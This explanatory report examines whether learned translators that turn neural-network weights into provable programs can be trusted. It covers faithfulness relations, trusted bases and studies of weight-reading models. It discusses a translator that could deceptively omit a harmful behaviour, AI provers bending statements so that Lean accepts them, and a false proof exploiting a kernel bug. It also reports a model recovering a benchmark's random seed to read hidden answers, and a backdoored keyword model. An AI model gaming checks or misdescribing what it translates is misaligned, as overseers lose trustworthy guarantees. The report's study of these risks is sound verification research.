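# Trusting a learned translator between neural network weights and formal proofs

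## The translation step between a network's weights and a proof

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the network does well on examples. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers already apply it to chip designs, compilers and operating systems. Neural networks are harder to verify, partly because a trained network has millions of weights and no visible program structure.

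Some researchers therefore want to translate the network into a program before proving anything. A second AI model, called a *learned translator*, reads the weights of the trained *source network* and writes an *extracted program* that is supposed to do the same thing. The proof is then about the program. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) sets out an ambitious version of this plan. We can learn something about the source network from a proof about the extracted program only if the translation is *faithful*, meaning that the network and the program agree, in a stated sense, on a stated set of inputs.

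### Networks, specifications and proofs

The simplest networks are stacks of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of constants b, and applies a fixed function f to the result:

y = f(Ax + b)

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. Once training has fixed A and b for every layer, the network is a function with one output for each input.

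*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two small examples that show why this definiteness is of limited help. Both networks pass two numbers, x₁ and x₂, through three ReLU units and combine the results into one output. In the first network, the units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and the output is the sum of the first two minus the third. Since ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) equals x₂, the output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. The second network has the same shape, but its weights are numbers like 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Most readers would guess from these results that it also returns roughly the larger input. That guess is within 0.07 of the output when both inputs are between 1 and 10, but at (0, −100) the network returns 99.98, while the larger input is 0.

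A formal specification states a requirement in a language with an exact meaning. For a network f, it usually pairs a precondition P on the input with a postcondition Q on the output, and requires that Q(f(x)) hold for every x where P(x) holds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. One of its specifications rules out the advice "clear of conflict" whenever another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Many things people want from a network are hard to specify this way. Bollig points out that a formula for which pictures show a dog would be extremely hard to write, and that anyone who had one would probably not need the network. In practice, specifications cover narrower properties, for instance that a small change to an image does not change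 its label.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that software does the checking. The most relevant software here is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose proof checker is called the *kernel*. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. It may still reject true ones, for example because the proof it is given has a gap.

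Finding a proof takes far more work than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length, so finding one means searching an enormous space. Checking only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for the MetaMath system that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, stressed that the checker doesn't need to be as sophisticated as the search that found the proof.

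Recent large proofs show the gap between the two tasks. In 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude produced a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. In November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, and about a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The certification didn't require anyone to read all 17 million lines, which would have been impossible in that time.

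### The proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro divide building provably safe software into four tasks: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In their scheme, the algorithm is discovered by training a neural network. They want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. A language model can write the code directly, or a second AI with full access to the trained network can work out what the network has learned and convert that into code. They call the second approach "artificial neuroscience", though the field is usually called mechanistic interpretability. Finally, AI searches for the proof.

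The paper argues that the conversion should work because networks owe their success to how they learn. A network's output changes smoothly with its weights, so training can improve the weights a little at a time, whereas a search over ordinary programs has to try one discrete possibility after another. The paper claims that once the algorithm exists, conventional software can run it just as efficiently. This may be right about efficiency, but it assumes that what the network has learned can be written in a form short and orderly enough to reason about. The same paper describes the inner workings of language models as far too messy for easy verification. The mess may be only in how networks store an algorithm, or it may be in the algorithm itself, in which case the code would be messy too.

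Under the plan, AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. The reason for this rule is that people can check a proof without knowing the motives of whoever produced it, and that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a falsehood. Recent practice has departed somewhat from the rule's wording. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude, under close human supervision, wrote a new checker for Lean and a proof that it is consistent relative to set theory. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Users therefore have a better reason to rely on the new checker than trust in the AI that wrote it, which seems to be what the rule was meant to ensure.

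In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro counted writing the code and proving it correct as the two really hard tasks. Proof writing has improved a lot since then. This helps less with converting weights into code, because a stronger prover proves more theorems about whatever program it receives, even one that misdescribes the network. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the proved code to run in place of the network, which changes what the proof has to cover. The full difficulty arises when the network stays in service and the extracted program only describes it.

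### From the running network to the theorem

In that case a chain of five objects connects the thing that acts in the world to the thing somebody has proved.

| Object | What it is | Input to the proof checker? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed network | The source network as it runs, on particular hardware and software, with finite-precision arithmetic | No |
| Stored weights | The file of numbers that training produced | No |
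| Formal model of the weights | The network as a mathematical function, with an exact definition of every operation | Only if the theorem mentions it |
| Extracted program | The code or formal description that the learned translator wrote | Yes |
| Theorem | The claim that the extracted program meets the specification, with its proof | Yes |

A guarantee must carry over from the bottom of this chain to the top, and it can fail at any link. Near the top, the failures come from conversion and rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that existing verification tools analyse a copy of the network converted to a standard file format, and that most publications assume, without saying so, that the result also holds for the original. That assumption can be wrong. Other researchers have found inputs on which a network violates a property in floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers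 normally use, even though a verifier had established that property for the same network over exact real numbers.

Translating the stored weights of a simple network into a formal model is routine. Bollig shows how to turn any ReLU network mechanically into a logical formula about sums and inequalities of real numbers, and an algorithm exists that decides whether such a formula is true. This translation involves no learning, but the formula contains a piece for every unit in the network. Verifying even simple networks is NP-complete, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, so the running time of every known method explodes in the worst case. A learned translator could make proofs feasible by replacing millions of weights with an equivalent program of perhaps twenty lines. However, it has to interpret the weights to produce that program, and its interpretation can be wrong.

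### A valid proof about the wrong program

Suppose a learned translator reads Bollig's second network and writes a program that returns the larger of the two inputs. Suppose also that the specification requires the output to be at most zero whenever both inputs are. The program satisfies this, and every sound checker will accept the proof, which takes a line or two. But the network violates the specification, since it returns 99.98 at (0, −100). The proof is valid, but for a different function. The checker never received the weights, so no improvement to it would have revealed the problem.

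Mathematicians know this difficulty from working with proof assistants. Pollack separates two questions that people often confuse, whether something is a theorem and which theorem it is. A machine can answer only the first. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the line as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it. Mismatches also occur when the proof is valid. OpenAI published 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code in October 2026, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI never said that it did). Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with its Lean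 version and found that the two do not correspond. They add that an AI judged by whether Lean accepts its output can easily change the meaning of the text to get it accepted. A learned translator under pressure to produce provable programs would face much the same incentive.

The network case is more hopeful in one respect, because weights are not ambiguous. Machines cannot answer Pollack's second question because one side of the comparison is informal, and no formula can determine what a mathematician meant by an English sentence. Bastounis and colleagues likewise trace the extreme difficulty of faithful translation to the ambiguity of natural language. With a formal model of the weights, the network and the extracted program are both mathematical objects, and someone can try to prove that they agree on given inputs. Whether they agree may take a lot of computation to establish, but it is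 the sort of question a machine can answer.

### Three ways to get a translation wrong

A learned translator might make an accidental error, such as dropping the minus sign in front of ReLU(−x₂) when translating Bollig's first network. The resulting program is wrong whenever x₂ is negative and right otherwise.

The translator might also guess a plausible program. Programs that return the larger of two numbers are common, so if the weights look roughly right, a model trained on a lot of human code may write down the familiar program without establishing that the weights implement it. This is arguably more troublesome than an accidental mistake, because the guess will tend to agree with the network on the ordinary inputs that a human reviewer would try.

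The translator might also misrepresent the network deliberately. If the source network responds harmfully to some rare input, a deceptive translator could describe everything else accurately and omit that response.

People who have to judge the translator's character need to know which of these they are dealing with. A sound check of the translation does not. Let N be the network, M the extracted program, D the *domain* (the set of inputs over which the claim is to hold) and ε the largest difference anyone is prepared to tolerate. If the check is sound, then acceptance implies

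|N(x) − M(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D.

This condition does not depend on the translator. If the network and program differ by more than ε on any input in D, the check rejects the translation, whether the cause was a lost minus sign, a careless guess or deliberate deception. It may also accept a guess that happens to be accurate enough. For example, "returns the larger input" is a faithful description of Bollig's second network if D contains only inputs between 1 and 10 and ε is 0.07. With spot checks, the translator's motive does matter, because a translator that can predict which inputs the testers will try can make its program correct on those. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, posed a version of this problem decades ago, and one response was to check each output instead of trusting the compiler.

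The argument depends on the check being sound, and a check that is good enough to catch honest mistakes may not be good enough to stop an adversary. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check certain arguments in one kind of definition, and the false proof exploited the omission. According to the release note in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the same bug would have allowed a proof of any statement. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. An honest mistake would be very unlikely to trigger both bugs at once, but a capable system searching for anything that passes can find such a combination.

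### The trusted base

The *trusted base* of a guarantee is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For a machine-checked theorem, it includes the proof checker and what Pollack describes as a stack beneath it: the compiler that built the checker, the operating system, and the physical machine. It also includes the specification, since a proof that a system meets the wrong requirement is of little use. Anything outside the base can be unreliable without weakening the guarantee. The AI that searched for the proof is outside the base because the checker will reject a bad proof.

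Bugs tend to turn up in the parts that no proof covers. A post on kirancodes.me describes two in lean-zip, a file-compression library whose compression and decompression code had been proved correct in Lean. One was in the module that reads archive files, which had no theorems about it. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

Known methods can shrink the base or spread the risk. De Moura describes a second version of Claude's checker, written in a different programming language, Rust, so that a fault in one compiler or runtime is unlikely to affect both. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several checkers by different authors and used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis. For extracted programs, the most important precaution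 is this check of the statement, which would mean confirming that the theorem is about these particular weights.

If nobody checks the learned translator, it becomes part of the trusted base. A guarantee about the network would then depend on both a readable proof checker, perhaps a few hundred lines long, and a large trained model that people cannot read. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule keeps unverified AI out of the proof checker, but an unchecked translator would introduce it at an earlier step in the verification.

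## How learned translators turn weights into programs, and how often they are right

An unchecked translator is acceptable in the trusted base only if it is almost always right. Researchers have tried four approaches to translating weights: a pipeline that distils small networks into Python, a model trained specifically to decompile weights, a method that rewrites a transformer exactly and then simplifies the result, and general language models that receive the weights and a question. The approaches' success rates are hard to compare because each team judged its output against a different standard.

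### Distilling recurrent networks into Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built an early version of the conversion that Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed (Tegmark was on the team). Their system, MIPS, works on recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a memory, the hidden state h, between items. At step i it computes

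hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

where xᵢ is the new item, yᵢ is the output, and f and g are small ReLU networks.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly, then simplifies its weights. If the hidden-state update is linear apart from added constants, multiplying the hidden state by an invertible matrix and undoing the effect elsewhere in the weights leaves the outputs unchanged. MIPS uses such changes to make the weights simpler, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, the program extracted without simplifying the weights has lines like `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With simplified weights, the program keeps the last five numbers and sums them.

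Next, MIPS runs the network on training examples and records the hidden states. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 states fall into four tight clusters, which represent the current output digit and the carry, each one bit. In other networks the states lie on a regular grid, where each point represents a few whole numbers. Once every cluster has a label, MIPS writes f and g as lookup tables and searches for short formulas that reproduce them.

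These steps are hand-written algorithms, so MIPS is not strictly a learned translator. But it generalises from samples, and can go wrong in the same way as a learned translator. Its brute-force search accepts a formula that fits 100 data points. If the search finds none, MIPS inserts a placeholder so that the pipeline still produces a program, though a wrong one.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw example inputs and outputs but not the networks, solved 30. Most of the failures that Michaud and colleagues describe have one of two causes. In some networks, noise in the hidden states puts a few wrong integers into the lookup table, so no simple formula fits. Other networks store information in continuous quantities, for instance when they find the most frequent number in a list, so there are no clusters to label.

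A task counted as solved if the Python program performed it with 100% accuracy. This tests the program against the task, not against the network. The team had dropped every task that its networks failed to learn perfectly, so on solved tasks the program and network agree on the test data because both are correct. The team did not compare them on other inputs.

For binary addition, MIPS rediscovered the method taught in schools, with a carry that is 1 whenever at least two of the three incoming bits are 1. The team used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers. The network, however, had been given only short strings (the benchmark's lists have 10 or 20 items), and small errors in its hidden state might build up over a string of a thousand bits. The proof would not reveal those errors because it covers only the program.

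### Training a model to decompile

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a translator for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens (words, characters or other symbols) in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring information from other positions to the current one, and a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to these parts. Its `Select` picks out positions, `Aggregate` combines what is stored there, and `Map` applies a function at every position. Tracr compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out.

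A compiler makes it easy to produce training data for a decompiler. Thurnherr and Riesen generated random RASP programs, threw out those that Tracr rejected, compiled incorrectly or took minutes to compile, and kept about 533,000 programs with their weights. The programs have 5 to 12 lines, and the compiled transformers have 8 to 42 weight matrices. The decompiler is itself a transformer, adapted from OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper. Each input token contains the entries of one weight matrix, flattened into a single row, along with the matrix's shape and place in the network. The decompiler outputs a RASP program with four tokens per line, one for the function and three for its inputs.

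Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs. When it built each token on the ones it had already written, 26% of its outputs matched the original program exactly and 73% were functionally equivalent to it. Since 91% of the outputs compiled, roughly 18% compiled and ran but computed a different function. These errors are harder for a user to notice than a failure to compile, because the programs run just as correct ones do.

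The 73% figure also depends on the test for equivalence. When analysing their dataset, Thurnherr and Riesen treated two programs as the same function if their outputs matched on each of 1,000 input sequences. They describe no other test for the decompiler's outputs, so the 73% presumably rests on sampling too. In one of their examples, the original and decompiled programs differ only in that one computes |x| and the other max(x, 0). These functions disagree when x is negative, but here x is a count and can't be negative. A checker that allowed negative x would reject this correct translation.

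Weights from Tracr are also unusually easy to read because they are mostly zeros in a regular arrangement, while ordinary training produces dense weights with no visible order. The best decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled, so the method can't be used on large models unless that ratio falls greatly.

### Rewriting exactly, then simplifying

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work with small transformers trained in the ordinary way. Each has up to four layers and performs a single task, such as sorting a list or copying a string.

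The first step is pure algebra. In a transformer built like OpenAI's GPT-2, the vector at position i starts out as the sum of a token part and a position part, Etᵢ + Ppᵢ. Here tᵢ and pᵢ are lists of zeros with a single 1 that marks which token it is and where it stands, and E and P are weight matrices. An attention head uses two more matrices, Q and K, to score how much position i should draw on position j:

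(Etᵢ + Ppᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (Etⱼ + Ppⱼ)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one for each pairing of token and position. The token-to-token term is tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)tⱼ. The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, so a person can read off which tokens attend to which. Huang and colleagues continue like this through all the layers and write each piece as a line in D-RASP, their dialect of RASP.

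One operation doesn't fit. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean x̄ from a vector x and divides by s(x), which is roughly the vector's standard deviation. Because s(x) changes with x, the sum no longer splits into separate terms. The method therefore assumes that a constant can take the place of the division:

((x − x̄)/s(x))·γ + β becomes (x − x̄)·γ′ + β

The team proves that if the two sides are exactly equal, a D-RASP program with the same input-output behaviour as the transformer exists and can be computed from the weights. In a trained network the two sides are at best nearly equal, so strictly speaking the theorem applies to a slightly altered network.

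The exact program is far too long to read because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines. In the second step, Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each part of the program and train the gates to shut off as many parts as possible while keeping the outputs close to the network's. They then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with entries from a library, such as "select the position whose token matches this one". For the most-frequent-character network, only three lines remain, which build a histogram of the characters and predict the one with the highest count.

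No theorem covers the second step. The team tests it on random inputs of up to 150 tokens and measures match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the simplified program makes the same prediction as the network at every position the network was trained to predict. A decompilation counts as successful if its match accuracy is at least 90%, so a successful program may disagree with the network on up to one input in ten. The team picks the shortest successful program, even if a longer one is more accurate.

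By this standard, the method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks where some network had learned to handle longer inputs than it was trained on. It also worked on 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as balanced brackets) where some network had done the same. It failed on the three tasks and three languages where no network generalised in this way. Huang and colleagues take the failures as evidence that those networks contain no short program, which is plausible. They also doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, though parts of one might be.

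Some of the successful programs still have opaque lines. One line of the sorting program contains a piece of the original network that no library entry could replace. The researchers inferred what it does from twelve sample inputs, and their description could be wrong even if the program itself is correct.

Still, the two-step design would help a checker. To the extent that the normalisation assumption holds, errors can enter only during simplification, when a short program replaces a long one known to be correct.

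### Language models that read weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three co-authors reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could read and write the weights of small networks directly, which they called weight-space programming. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) recounts that Astra could identify the game a small network had learned to play from its weights. Astra also wrote a network for the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without tools, that scored 517 points. A network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million training steps, although this baseline was probably weak.

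Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, spent three days replicating and extending these results. Astra wrote three new Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. The team then asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to independently translate an Astra-written network into Python. Each model received the weights, the architecture, and the game's rules and source code. It could analyse the weights with Python but was told not to run the network or simulate the game. Nothing enforced this rule, but another agent later checked that neither model had broken it.

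Astra finished in about four minutes and Opus 5.5 in about six. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tested, and over 1,000 games they averaged 502.9 points, the same as the network. The two models gave the same account of how the network works. In the first layer, two units compute the ball's direction and another four compute where it will come down. The second layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. No other translator described here has done as well, but how much the 49,189 matches prove depends on how the team chose the states and on what a guarantee would have to cover.

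Two further tests suggest that the models did not simply recognise Breakout and write a sensible player. In the first, they decompiled weaker networks, including one that scores 14 and one that scores 1, and matched them in every tested state, even where the networks made mistakes that a sensible player would not have made. In the second, the team withheld all information about the game, and both models still produced programs that reproduced the network's outputs.

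The more serious reservation is that Astra had written the network. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Many of its weights are in the hundreds, so units switch fully on or off like conditions in a program. A network trained on the game has almost no zero weights, and the median size of its weights is 0.08. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in 21 model-written transformers for language tasks, in which 99% of the parameters are exactly zero and most of the rest are small integers or powers of two. The paper suggests that the model first works out a symbolic solution and then expresses it in weights. Reading such a network means recovering a program that its author put there, much as with Tracr.

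Even here, whether a translation is exact can depend on which boards it has to cover. The decision units in Astra's network are always fully on or off, so the decompiled programs match it even on boards that could never occur in play. Opus 5.5 had written a Breakout network with smaller weights, which can be translated exactly into rules only on boards that can occur.

#### Networks that came from training

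The results are much weaker for trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games, Whac-A-Mole and two of their own design, and gave Astra the weights but no tools. In every run it recovered the layout, such as the nine holes in Whac-A-Mole. An earlier, less trained network used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But Astra mostly missed the mechanics. It inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action. In a game where a spaceship fires at a falling asteroid, Astra never identified that the ship was firing. A heatmap of the first layer's weights also shows the layout, so these runs add little beyond that plot.

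The comparison with Breakout is not quite fair, because both the tools and the kind of network changed. Astra had Python and the game's source code when it decompiled its own network, but had neither when it read the trained ones. Two other studies help to separate the effect of tools from the effect of training.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks to predict deaths among simulated brain haemorrhage patients. They planted a relationship in the data, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold, and asked Astra to write a short formula that reproduces the network. Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but it became unreliable at 3,457 weights. For one type of relationship it succeeded in one run of three, and its formulas accounted for only 33–39% of the variation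 in the network's output. According to Astra's output, it could not do the calculation it had planned, so it approximated the network around one typical patient and applied that approximation to everyone else.

With a calculator, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and its formulas accounted for 88–98% of the variation. It did just as well when the calculator gave it only the network's predictions and hid the weights, which is useful for people auditing models whose weights they cannot see. But a formula obtained this way describes the network on the inputs somebody tried, and it would probably miss a response to one rare input.

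The other study, *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026), gave Astra Python and 1,461 problems of constructing, changing and analysing networks, and let it run a network at most 50 times per problem. Astra solved 83% of them, including all 448 in which the weights alone determine the answer. In one group of those 448, the networks had six internal counters, and Astra had to find how many steps each output takes to repeat, a number that can exceed 10¹³. Astra read the length of each counter's cycle from the weights and combined the lengths using the Chinese remainder theorem, without running the network.

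Of Astra's 243 failures, 241 involved weights that came from training, so trained weights remain difficult even with tools. Most of these problems also depended on how the network treats real photographs that Astra never saw. The gap may not last, since the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved 29 of 30 problems chosen because Astra had done badly on them, compared with Astra's 13.

#### Tracing or recognising

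A reader can identify a network correctly without following its computation. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 per network, as plain text and without tools. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of vehicles and animals in ten classes. Opus 5.5 named the collection and noticed that the network's outputs fall into two groups, matching the vehicles and the animals.

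Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which leaves the computation and its accuracy unchanged. Opus 5.5 found the two groups in their new positions but named the classes in the standard CIFAR-10 order, and it misinterpreted all nine pairs of classes that it tried to interpret. It mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. It also misidentified, with 70% confidence, a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

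Other errors came from following only part of the computation. For a network that tells cats from dogs, Opus 5.5 examined 10 of the 78 hidden units and concluded that the evidence was strongest in the top row of the image, where heads and ears would be, but over all 78 units it is strongest in the second row. Ahmed ran most of these tests once, on a single model, and points out that nobody could follow 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. The audit therefore shows that models may give a familiar answer instead of none when they can't trace a computation, but not that they lack the ability to trace one.

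*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found something similar when it tested models on 42 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol had the best score for reading networks, 0.928 out of 1, but these tasks involve identifying things like the environment a network was trained in, which is much less than a complete program. In another group of tasks, the model must judge whether a change to a network is hard or impossible, given what the network has learned. Three Claude models scored about 0.5 on these, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. The true scores may be higher, because runs flagged by the benchmark's automatic audit count as zero until someone reviews them. Even so, there is little reason to rely on a translator to report that it has failed to understand a network.

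### Errors a checker has to catch

A checker has to compare the extracted program with the weights, because testing only how well the program does its task, though easier, could accept a wrong translation or reject a correct one. A perfect binary adder would pass such a test even if the network adds long numbers incorrectly. An exact translation of the Breakout network that scores 1 would fail, even though it is the right program for a proof about that network.

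The comparison also has to cover rare inputs. A match accuracy of 90% and a formula's 96% of variation explained are both averages, which can be high even if the program leaves out the one input that matters. Goworek and colleagues trained a small language model to produce gibberish whenever a particular keyword appears. Astra compared its weights with those of a clean model and identified the poisoned one in all 10 runs, but never found the keyword. It attributed the gibberish to some rarely used tokens that had probably changed because they appeared in the gibberish. A program based on that account could behave correctly on ordinary text and still be wrong about the keyword.

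Some translation errors concern the facts used to justify a simplification. One of the problems set by Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani was to merge parts of two photo classifiers into a smaller network. Astra noticed that most of the units had no negative weights or constants and could never receive negative inputs. The ReLU in such a unit never changes anything, so the unit is linear and easy to merge with others. This argument holds for every possible photograph, and all 70 attempts passed. In a related problem, Astra made the same simplification without establishing that the ReLUs changed nothing. It tested the result on artificial images that it had also used to choose which units to keep, and these tests did not reveal the error. In the hardest version of that problem, 2 of 10 attempts passed. A checker therefore has to prove such facts from the weights or require a proof of them, rather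 than rely on the translator's claims or on tests the translator designed.

The translator may also attack the check. In early versions of some problems, Astra exploited traces that the benchmark's software had left in the files. Training had left some of the networks' initial random weights unchanged, and Astra tried to work out the random number generator's seed from them. It succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts, and in one case it regenerated the initial weights and read off the hidden answers. The researchers threw out these results and rebuilt the problems, after which Astra's passes on one problem fell from four out of five to none. A checker that depends on keeping its test inputs secret is exposed to the same kind of attack.

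## What counts as a faithful translation, and what tests can show

Anyone checking a translation must first define what it means for the program to agree with the network. The definition has to be strict enough that theorems proved about the program also hold for the network, but one that is too strict rejects programs that would have been good enough. How strict it should be depends on the theorem and the inputs the theorem has to cover.

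### Relations between a network and a program

With N, M and D standing for the network, the program and the domain as before, the strictest relation is exact equality:

N(x) = M(x) for every x in D.

This is the right relation when an almost correct program is useless. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle network that the trading firm built by hand. The network computes the MD5 hash of a text, a scrambled 128-bit number, and outputs 1 only if the hash equals a stored value. A program that got one bit of the hash wrong would fail to recognise the right text.

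It is also reasonable to require exact equality when D is small enough to check completely. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, gave a language model the weights of small recurrent networks that play repeated games, and asked which state machine each network implements. Crayton checked the answers on every sequence of opponent moves up to ten rounds long, and 62 of 66 were right. This check is conclusive for games of up to ten rounds but doesn't cover longer ones.

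If the output is a quantity, such as a steering angle, exact equality would reject a program merely for using rounder numbers. ε-equivalence tolerates small errors:

|Nₖ(x) − Mₖ(x)| ≤ ε for every output k and every x in D.

Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, point out that approximate relations like this one need not be transitive. If a program is within ε of the network, and a simplified version is within ε of the program, the simplified version may be up to 2ε from the network. A translator that simplifies in ten steps must therefore divide one error allowance among them.

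A classifier scores every class and picks the one with the highest score. Users of a classifier may not care about the scores at all, only that

argmaxₖ Nₖ(x) = argmaxₖ Mₖ(x) for every x in D,

where argmax gives the number of the highest-scoring class. (This needs a rule for ties. Bollig takes the lowest number.) ε-equivalence does not guarantee the same top class, and the same top class does not guarantee ε-equivalence. The scores (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) differ by only 0.02 but pick different classes, whereas (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) pick the same class and differ by 0.48.

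Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, compare trained networks with pruned copies, which have some of the weights removed. They note that the two typically won't pick the same class everywhere in a large part of the input space, because pruning always changes the behaviour somewhere. They therefore require the same class only where the original network is confident. An extracted program usually simplifies a network much more than pruning does, so a test of it will probably also have to allow some disagreement near the boundaries between classes.

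Sometimes even the top class is more than anyone acts on. If g is the function that turns an output into a decision, the relation is

g(N(x)) = g(M(x)) for every x in D.

Suppose a bank's network estimates the probability that a borrower will default, and the bank lends if the estimate is below 5%. The program can then output 70% where the network outputs 40%, since the bank would refuse the loan in both cases. For the collision-avoidance network discussed earlier, g might return only whether the advice is "clear of conflict".

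All the relations so far hold on every input in D. A weaker one limits how often the network and the program disagree on inputs drawn from a probability distribution P:

Pr[N(x) ≠ M(x)] ≤ η.

A statistical guarantee is enough for a task like sorting mail, where the inputs come from a stable source and each mistake does little harm. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of guarantee for networks that classify sequences of numbers, such as share prices. The method extracts a small machine that stores a few earlier values and compares new ones with them. The method uses the network only to label examples, so it works for any architecture. Hong and colleagues can prove exactly how far an input has to change before the machine's answer flips, but they say that the guarantee for the network is statistical.

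Finally, the program can return a set of allowed outputs instead of a single one. The relation is then one-sided:

N(x) ∈ M(x) for every x in D.

A one-sided translation suits requirements that the network never do something, because if every output in M(x) is acceptable, the network's output is too. For Bollig's second network, with both inputs between 1 and 10, such a program could return the interval from 0.07 below the larger input to 0.07 above it. Many verification tools build such translations. Teuber and colleagues, for instance, pass a set of inputs through the network layer by layer. Where a ReLU unit is on for some of these inputs and off for others, they widen the set so that it still contains every possible value. However, a program that allows every output is a correct one-sided translation of any network, and it can't be used to prove anything about it. A one-sided translation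 also cannot show that the network will ever do something, such as raise an alarm, because the program may allow outputs that the network never produces.

### What carries over to the network

ε-equivalence is useful for classifiers as well, because a ranking carries over if the program's margin is wide enough. Suppose that each of the program's outputs is within ε of the network's throughout D, and that the program ranks output i above output j by more than 2ε throughout D. Then for every x in D,

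Nᵢ(x) ≥ Mᵢ(x) − ε > Mⱼ(x) + ε ≥ Nⱼ(x).

The first and last steps use ε-equivalence, and the middle step uses the margin. The network therefore ranks i above j throughout D. The margin has to exceed 2ε because the network can score i up to ε lower than the program does and j up to ε higher.

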